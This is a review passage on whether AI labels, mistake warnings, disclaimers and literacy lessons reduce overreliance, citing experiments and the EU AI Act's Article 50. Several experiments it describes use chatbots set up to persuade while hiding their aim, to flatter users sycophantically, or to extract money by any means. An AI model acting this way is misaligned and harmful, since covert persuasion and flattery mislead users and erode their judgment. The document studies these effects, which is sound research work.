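Some participants grew more doubtful when they saw the model hesitate and check itself repeatedly. Most others said they felt more confident because they understood the reasoning better. The study can't show which reaction led to better judgments. Its questions were so easy that, with each display, at least 16 of the 18 participants correctly judged whether the model's answer was right.

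Doubt of this kind may also be misplaced. One question asked how many clips a girl sold in total if she sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. Checking and refinement made up 65% of the steps in that trace, although the problem only requires adding 48 and 24. If a model rechecks such simple sums, repeated self-checks are weak evidence that its answer is wrong.

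## Labels and warnings

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. One sentence is enough to do this. Many chatbots also carry a standing notice that they can make mistakes. Such labels and notices cost almost nothing to add.

### What Article 50 requires

The duty falls on providers, mainly the companies that put a chatbot on the market under their own name. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, requires them to design the system so that people are clearly told they are interacting with AI, no later than the first interaction. The duty does not apply where this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", or to some systems that help to investigate crimes.

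The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "obvious" narrowly. A coding assistant that only professional developers can use may go without a label, but a chatbot open to the general public usually needs one because its users include children and others who might not realise what they are talking to. Under the guidelines, it isn't enough to bury a notice in the terms and conditions, call the chatbot an "assistant" or state only that "this system uses LLMs". The guidelines aren't binding, but breaking Article 50 itself can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

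Article 50 doesn't require a chatbot to indicate how likely an answer is to be wrong, which sources it drew on, what instructions the company gave it or how it produced the text. A separate paragraph requires providers to mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it, but that mark also shows only that the text came from an AI. In most cases a provider can show one prominent notice before the first conversation and then let the chatbot state every answer as confidently as before.

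The European Commission nevertheless expects the notice to help people avoid overreliance and "calibrate their trust". The notice is also meant to prevent fraud and impersonation, and a label is an obvious remedy when someone believes they are talking to a person. It is less clear why a label should reduce overreliance. In Colombatto and Fleming's experiments, people changed their answers more often in response to an algorithm than to an equally accurate person, so a label might even increase reliance.

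### An AI label and a fuller disclosure

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested a label of this kind in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 took effect. They had 1,500 UK adults each discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Its instructions were to persuade people with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that aim. Participants rated the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

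The chatbot was the same for everyone, but the researchers randomly varied what people learned about it:

- One group saw an ordinary chat window with no label.
- Another first saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge, explaining that their partner was a chatbot and not a person. They couldn't go on for ten seconds, and a banner repeated the message throughout the chat.
- The last group saw the same card with more on it. It warned that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion", named the position it would argue for and quoted its instructions, including the order to hide its purpose.

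Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with the AI label. It rose by only 6.3 points with the fuller disclosure.

### How to show that a label does nothing

The first two figures are close, but this doesn't show that the label had no effect, since a small or noisy study can miss even a large one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they decided to treat any effect smaller than 3.7 points in either direction as practically equivalent to none. They then tested the claim that the label reduced persuasion by at least 3.7 points and the claim that it increased persuasion by at least that much. If the data are inconsistent with both claims, the effect probably lies between those limits.

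After adjustment for people's starting attitudes, the estimated effect of the label was an increase of 0.06 points. Its standard error, which indicates how far such an estimate typically strays by chance, was 1.23. The test measures how many standard errors separate the estimate from each limit:

distance from the lower limit = (0.06 + 3.7) ÷ 1.23 ≈ 3.1

distance from the upper limit = (3.7 − 0.06) ÷ 1.23 ≈ 3.0

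Both distances are well above the required minimum of about 1.64. An equivalent test is to check that the 90% confidence interval, here −1.97 to 2.08, fits between the limits.

The limits were fairly generous. A reduction of 3.7 points would be 29% of the chatbot's effect without a label, so a label that removed a quarter of that effect could have counted as making no difference. But the interval is narrower than the limits, and it suggests that the label reduced persuasion by no more than about 2 points, or a sixth of the effect without a label.

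The prominent label made so little difference because it told participants something they already knew. When the researchers asked participants afterwards who they had been talking to, 98% of the group without a label said an AI chatbot, compared with 99% in the other two groups. Of those who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it. Nearly 30% of the group without a label also said they remembered seeing one.

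The result may not apply where people could easily mistake an AI system for a person, such as on the phone or on social media. A label would give people new information there, and preventing that mistake has some value even if the label does not change overreliance.

### Knowing what the chatbot wants

The fuller disclosure gave people information they couldn't be sure of from the conversation. Compared with the AI label alone, it made them more aware that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and they reported arguing against it more in their heads. About 15.5% also disagreed openly in the chat, using phrases such as "I disagree" or "not convinced", roughly twice the share in the other groups. They wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no label, so they didn't escape persuasion by leaving early.

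A smaller shift in opinion isn't necessarily better, because most of these policies have no agreed right answer and some of the 12.6-point shift may have been a reasonable response to good evidence. The attitude ratings don't show whether people who knew the chatbot's purpose discounted its weak arguments in particular or all its arguments equally.

The disclosure covered the chatbot's aim, its method and its instructions to hide that aim, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose policies on which a chatbot had shifted opinions in an earlier study. That gave the disclosures a persuasive effect to reduce, but it also makes the results a poor guide to how persuasive chatbots are in general.

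A campaign has little reason to publish such instructions voluntarily. People who read them found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, whereas the AI label had no such effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest using the EU's rules on political advertising as a model, which require advertisements to name their sponsor but don't cover chatbots. The researchers also want disclosures to be binding and open to audit, since a company could misreport what it had told its chatbot to do.

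### Warning people about flattery

The campaign's chatbot tried to move people towards a position they might not hold, whereas a sycophantic chatbot flatters users and confirms what they already think. Earlier experiments found that sycophancy made people less willing to repair a quarrel.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a warning protects people from a sycophantic chatbot's influence. Each of the 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict from their own life, such as a time they had excluded somebody. The chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, was instructed to treat whatever they had done as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable".

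One group saw no banner above the chat. A second saw "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third read that the chatbot was an AI and that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The fourth saw the same warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

The table compares each banner with no banner. The unit is the standard deviation, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

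| | AI label | Flattery warning | Flattery warning with harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | under 0.08 either way | −0.18* | −0.16* |
| Trust in its performance | under 0.08 either way | −0.11* | −0.11* |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Intention to make amends | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The AI label again had no detectable effect. The flattery warnings lowered trust only slightly. The largest effect, 0.18, would move someone from the middle of the trust ratings to about the 43rd percentile. The warnings also made people a little less likely to say they would use the chatbot again, but did not reliably change how people judged their own conduct or whether they intended to put things right.

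Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a sycophantic chatbot without reducing its influence. The evidence that warnings don't reduce its influence is weaker than it sounds, because the estimated fall in people's belief that they were in the right (0.08 or 0.09) is nearly as large as the fall in their trust in the chatbot's performance (0.11). Only the fall in trust was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two effects differ.

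The researchers had also decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter. The experiment can't rule out that each flattery warning reduced people's belief that they were right by about 0.2. The evidence is firmer for the longest warning's effect on people's intention to make amends, which it probably raised by less than 0.1, if at all.

Everyone in the experiment talked to the flattering chatbot. Without a comparison group that talked to a neutral one, researchers cannot calculate how much the flattery influenced participants or what share of that influence a warning removed. They also measured making amends by whether participants agreed with statements such as "I should apologize for what happened", and did not check who apologised.

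Ibrahim and colleagues offer several reasons why a warning might fail. Flattery may work by making people feel understood, and the warnings left that feeling intact. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters its users without believing it is flattering them personally. The experiment doesn't test either explanation.

The warnings were also vaguer than the disclosure about the campaign's chatbot. That disclosure, which cut persuasion by 0.25 standard deviations, named the exact position the chatbot would defend. A warning that a chatbot may agree with you "even when you are wrong" leaves you to decide whether you are wrong, which is what you wanted advice about. But the experiments differ in many other ways, and people may hold on to a good opinion of themselves more firmly than to an opinion about tax policy.

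### "Remember to verify this information"

Both experiments measured influence on opinions. In 2024, Bo and colleagues instead measured how often people followed wrong answers. They tested three changes to GPT-4o's advice on law-school admission questions and on estimating how many beans were in a jar.

One group of the study's 400 participants saw a disclaimer at the end of every piece of advice. It began "Remember to verify this information" and added that the chatbot might not know the full context. The researchers highlighted uncertain words for a second group. A third group got an argument that didn't state the answer it supported, so participants had to work out the answer themselves.

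The table shows how often people switched to the chatbot's answer on the law-school questions when it contradicted their own. The ratio is the first column divided by the second, calculated from unrounded figures.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
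| Answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

The other two changes reduced reliance on wrong advice the most, but people also seemed to follow less of the right advice. The disclaimer reduced reliance on wrong advice without reducing reliance on right advice, and it was the only change that significantly improved the ratio. It was also the only change where people's confidence rose less after following wrong advice than after following right advice, and it added little to the time they spent on the advice.

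This result is encouraging for a single line of text, but the evidence is weak. There were only two law-school questions, and each percentage comes from fewer than 100 decisions. The researchers made many comparisons, so one or two could be statistically significant by chance. The disclaimer also made no significant difference to how many questions people got right in the end.

In the task with jars of beans, the disclaimer seems only to have made people more cautious. They moved more than halfway towards good advice 74% of the time with the disclaimer and 80% without it. For bad advice, the figures were 53% with it and 61% without. The ratio of the good-advice rate to the bad-advice rate barely changed (1.38 with the disclaimer, compared with 1.32 without).

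### "ChatGPT can make mistakes"

The disclaimer that Bo and colleagues used asked people to do something, whereas the notice under a typical chat window only states a fact. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested the standard wording in a randomized trial and, as their title indicates, found that it failed (*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*). The participants were medical students using ChatGPT for diagnostic reasoning, according to the review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026). They should be better placed to act on such a warning than most people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms, because they have more relevant knowledge.

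Two earlier results are consistent with this. Liao and Sundar's warning icon did not lower trust. In Kim and colleagues' study of hedges, participants still overrelied on AI answers a good deal after reading a general warning, but everyone who saw AI answers had read it, so the study can't show what effect the warning had.

In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) argues that a disclaimer can backfire by making a chatbot seem honest. Todkar bases this on a few written comments from a survey of 52 people and reports no comparison of trust ratings with and without disclaimers, so the survey can't show that disclaimers raise trust.

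### A warning on every answer

There is a simple argument that a constant warning can't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a share *a* of a chatbot's answers is right, and a warning appears on a share *r* of the right answers and a share *w* of the wrong ones. For an answer that carries the warning:

chance that it is right = *a* × *r* ÷ (*a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *w*)

If every answer carries the warning, *r* and *w* are both 1, and the formula reduces to *a*. For a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, an answer with the warning then has a 90% chance of being right. If the warning appeared on only 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, that chance would fall to 75%.

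A warning shown with every answer can correct someone who thinks chatbots never make mistakes. But someone who learns that one answer in ten is wrong doesn't know which one, so with no other clue and no chance to check, they should still follow every answer.

A warning that is the same on every answer doesn't show which answers are wrong, but it may change how carefully people read. The disclaimer on the law-school questions was the same on right and wrong advice, yet people seemed to get better at telling the two apart. Kim and colleagues found something similar with hedges that they had placed at random. In both cases, readers must have found the mistakes themselves or looked up the answers.

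The disclaimer may have helped with the law-school questions but not with the beans in a jar because readers could check the chatbot's advice only on the law-school questions. Those questions contain everything a reader needs to test the chatbot's argument, but nobody can count beans hidden in the middle of a jar. Bo and colleagues point out that the advice about the beans was also longer and more detailed, so it took more effort to read.

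### Getting used to it

If a constant warning works only by making people more careful, it helps only as long as they stay careful. Psychologists call it habituation when a response to a repeated signal weakens. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure by Design*, note that labels in a chat window can lose their effect this way, and that people have limited attention for them. The European Commission also acknowledges the problem, which it calls "banner blindness".

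None of the main experiments in this section could measure habituation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants had one conversation, as did those who talked to the flattering chatbot about their quarrels. Bo and colleagues' participants saw the disclaimer four times in about ten minutes. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may see the same notice thousands of times a year. The benefit of the disclaimer could therefore fade, and so could the much larger effect of revealing a chatbot's instructions, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge.

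People may have good reason to ignore a familiar warning. Someone who checks 20 recipes and finds nothing wrong has learned that checking recipes is rarely worth the effort. But when the same person asks about the dose of a medicine, they see the same notice, with nothing to show that this question needs more care.

Bo and colleagues suggest that disclaimers may suit new users or tools people open only occasionally. For regular use, they propose working the warning into the conversation in less predictable ways, or showing it only where errors are especially common. Varying the wording might hold people's attention for longer, but only the second approach would help users tell riskier answers from safer ones, because a missing warning would suggest that errors are less common.

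Under the Commission's guidelines, one notice is usually enough, but providers will probably need to repeat it in riskier settings, such as health or financial advice. The repeated notice still only has to tell people that they are talking to an AI system, which nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment knew without a label.

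## Teaching people how the text is generated

A short notice under a chat window can tell users that a chatbot makes mistakes, but explaining why takes a lesson. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues argue that teaching people how AI systems work and where they fail can help them decide when to rely on an answer. Few experiments have tested this.

### Four minutes of reading

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a short lesson with Estonian students in their last year of school. One randomly chosen group spent about four minutes reading a text that described ChatGPT as a statistical model trained to predict the next token, covered its limitations with screenshots of its mistakes, and gave tips on using it wisely. The comparison group read only the introduction, which said what ChatGPT is and what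 it does well.

All 36 students then worked on eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of GPT-4o's answer. Half the answers were wrong. Students first decided whether to use the answer, and those who said no chose from four other options.

| | Lesson | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers followed | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Right answers followed | 63.2% | 80.9% |
| Ratio of right to wrong | 1.3 | 1.4 |

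The 7-point difference in overreliance could easily be due to chance. With so few students, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of 13, so the study doesn't rule out a useful reduction. The 18-point drop in the use of right answers is statistically significant but also imprecise. If nine in ten answers had been right and students had behaved the same way, the lesson would have made them reject about 16 more right answers and less than one more wrong answer for every 100 answers they saw.

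The lesson may simply have made students suspicious of ChatGPT. Puppart and Aru doubt this, because suspicion should have reduced overreliance too. But students who had the lesson followed fewer incorrect answers as well as fewer correct ones, and the two drops are too uncertain to show whether they differ in size.

The design may exaggerate underreliance. When students rejected ChatGPT's answer, the researchers removed it from the options. A student who rejected it to solve the puzzle alone, and then reached the same answer, still counted as underrelying. The researchers also excluded five students who read the lesson in under 30 seconds, which may have left that group more patient, on average, than the other.

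Across both groups, students rejected 69 wrong answers but replaced only 22 of them (32%) with the correct one. This was not much better than the 25% they would have averaged by picking one of the four options at random.

Puppart and Aru link overreliance to fast thinking. Students who took longer over wrong answers followed fewer of them, but the same was true of right answers.

### Does the explanation add anything to the warnings?

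The Estonian lesson combined an explanation of how ChatGPT works with warnings and tips, so it can't show what the explanation contributed. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) separated the two in an experiment on health information with 500 American adults.

One group saw only the standard notice that AI can make mistakes. The other four read a series of cards about the risks of language models, either in general or for health. Two of these four first read cards explaining what causes these risks, such as that models generate text by probability and that the text is hard to trace to a source. Everyone then looked at the same five chatbot conversations and filled in a questionnaire.

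The groups that read risk cards reported less trust than the group that saw only the notice (2.7 out of 5 compared with 3.1). Explaining the causes lowered trust slightly further, but this extra effect narrowly missed statistical significance in the main test and narrowly reached it in a secondary one. Neither the risk cards nor the explanation made a clear difference to people's confidence in deciding when to use a chatbot.

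People's prior knowledge seemed to matter more. Those who did well on a two-question test about language models were more confident in deciding when to use a model if they had read the cards. Those who did badly lost more trust without becoming more confident. The researchers explored many such patterns, so these need confirmation. The study also measured only attitudes, not how much people relied on the models.

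### Two hours of practice

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils aged 13 to 15 learned how language models generate text, why that text can be wrong or incomplete, and why they shouldn't accept an answer just because it is fluent.

They then discussed common faults in chatbots' answers as a class before practising in small groups with prompts, the requests that people type into a chatbot. They predicted whether a prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the answer, and revised the prompt or asked a follow-up question if necessary.

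Two days later, 76 of these pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. A comparison group of 40 pupils did the same without having attended the workshop. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which pupils could use or replace. Half the prompts left out information that the chatbot needed, so they tended to produce generic or incomplete answers.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
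| Complete prompts accepted | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Incomplete prompts accepted | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Further questions asked after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The differences in the last three rows are statistically significant. The study has no rates of overreliance or underreliance, because accepting a prompt is not the same as accepting an answer. The closest measure is whether pupils judged the chatbot's answer correct. Pupils from the workshop distinguished more sharply between answers to complete and incomplete prompts.

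The workshop pupils also seem to have avoided the Estonian students' problem of rejecting too much. They accepted complete prompts about as often as the comparison group did, and their scores didn't suffer when they replaced one, whereas pupils in the comparison group scored about 4 points out of 20 lower on problems where they had done so. But the workshop pupils weren't significantly better overall at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop may have helped pupils act on their doubts rather than notice more problems.

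Several differences could explain why this lesson seemed to work better:

| | Estonian lesson | French workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | None | Judging answers and revising prompts |
| What students could do in the test | Accept or reject a screenshot | Rewrite the prompt and ask further questions |
| What was wrong | Errors in the chatbot's reasoning | Information missing from the prompt |
| How students got the lesson | At random | According to their class timetable |

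The Estonian students had read tips on writing prompts but had no chance to use them, whereas the French pupils could do in the test what they had practised in the workshop. The fault may also have been easier for the French pupils to find, since they could compare the suggested prompt with the problem on their exercise sheet.

The last row of the table is a reason for caution. The researchers didn't measure pupils' ability in science beforehand, so the workshop classes may have been better at it already. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. Either of these could have affected the difference in scores, which was only about one point out of 20.

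Pupils' self-rated trust in AI and attitudes to it hardly changed after the workshop. These ratings didn't predict how pupils handled the chatbot or how well they did, so a questionnaire alone would have missed most of the workshop's apparent effect.

### Playing the part of a model

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, used a 15-minute tutorial called LLMimic to teach people how language models are trained. The player takes the role of a model, first predicting the next token in a text, then imitating example answers, and finally picking the better of two acceptable answers. Wrong choices raise the player's "loss", the error score that training is meant to reduce in a real model.

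The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to LLMimic or to an 11-minute video about the history of AI. Each person then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to get money by any means without naming a cause, and a third helped book a hotel while promoting certain hotels as "Featured".

People who had played LLMimic rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, on a scale from 10 to 70, compared with 51.4 for those who had watched the video. Trust in AI fell from 5.1 to 4.7 out of 7 with LLMimic and from 4.9 to 4.5 with the video, so the drop can't be attributed to LLMimic in particular. Fan and colleagues suggest that trust fell because both activities covered AI's limitations, but the study had no comparison group that did neither.

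LLMimic lowered a chatbot's odds of persuading someone by 42%. A person with a 50% chance of giving in would instead have about a 37% chance. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with the odds falling by anywhere from 4% to 65%. The participants also knew they wouldn't lose any real money.

Neither trust nor self-rated literacy accounted for the effect, so something else about the tutorial must have made people harder to persuade. Players wrote persuasive messages about losing weight and saw how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details, whereas the comparison group watched a general history. The tutorial may therefore have worked by teaching people to recognise persuasion rather than by teaching them how a model generates text.

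In all three situations, including the request for charity, the chatbots succeeded less often with people who had played LLMimic. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial may make people more resistant to persuasion in general, whether it is manipulative or legitimate. They also see signs of discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had played LLMimic gave more to the charity on average ($72 compared with $63) and less to the chatbot that had no charitable cause ($43 compared with $61). But these comparisons leave out everyone who refused, so the remaining groups may differ in ways other than whether they played LLMimic.

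None of these choices had a right answer, so the experiment doesn't measure overreliance or underreliance. Someone who becomes harder to persuade to donate won't necessarily get better at noticing a wrong date.

### Feeling that one understands

A lesson could backfire by making people think they understand chatbots better than they do. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people believe they know how a zip or a bicycle works until they have to explain it in detail. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites a similar result for AI from Chromik and colleagues, whose participants felt they understood a system after reading explanations of it but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

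People may also trust an AI system more when they feel they understand it. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a language model explained charts and images that show what influenced an AI system's output. The explanations raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and their trust by 0.26, and the researchers' analysis links the increase in trust to the increase in perceived understanding. These results don't show that the understanding was false or the trust misplaced. They also concern explanations of particular outputs, not lessons about chatbots in general.

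There is little evidence that lessons about chatbots give people false confidence. Estonian students who had the lesson felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but they weren't more confident in their answers, and the estimate for overreliance went down. In the experiment by Zhou, Tu and colleagues, explaining the causes of the risks either lowered trust or left it unchanged. Among people who saw only the standard notice, those who knew less about language models trusted them more and were more confident about when to rely on them. This suggests that false confidence is more of a problem among people who haven't had a lesson.

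However, these lessons all covered how chatbots work as well as their faults. A purely technical explanation, such as a company's help page about how chatbots predict one word at a time, might have a different effect.

### Knowing how models work and spotting a wrong answer

One of the Estonian puzzles asked which of several objects was the heaviest. ChatGPT's working gave one of them a weight of −200 grams, yet 19 of the 36 students used its answer. Students could spot this mistake if they knew that weight can't be negative. Knowing that ChatGPT generates text token by token wouldn't reveal it, because ChatGPT produced its right answers the same way.

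Careful reading may matter more than technical knowledge here. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues logged how 77 people worked with a chatbot that gave them plausible misinformation. People who accepted little of it took care to understand the task and worked through the material in detail. Those who accepted a lot often skipped this step and copied whole paragraphs. The researchers only observed these habits, so the study can't show that teaching people to read carefully would help.

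People who know more about AI seem to rely on it more appropriately. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 study in which people with more of this knowledge were less prone to both overreliance and underreliance. In *The Decision to Verify*, people with higher chatbot literacy were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. But people who have learned about AI by themselves may also be more careful or better educated, so these findings are a poor guide to what a lesson would achieve.

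Lessons can be more specific about where an AI system fails. Puppart and Aru describe an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a short text warning people that an AI performed worse on unfamiliar data reduced overreliance. In another, by Morrill and Noetel, a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. The AI systems in this earlier research were simulated, and people may respond differently to a chatbot that writes fluent explanations.

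Puppart and Aru recommend that lessons also describe the tasks on which chatbots are reliable, which might have stopped their students from rejecting so many right answers. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues suggest giving the public plain summaries of how well a model can be expected to perform, since a test score of 85% means little to most people. Such guidance would need regular updates as models improve. A student who learned in 2024 to distrust ChatGPT on the seventh- and eighth-grade puzzles that GPT-4o got wrong would probably reject mostly right answers from a newer model.
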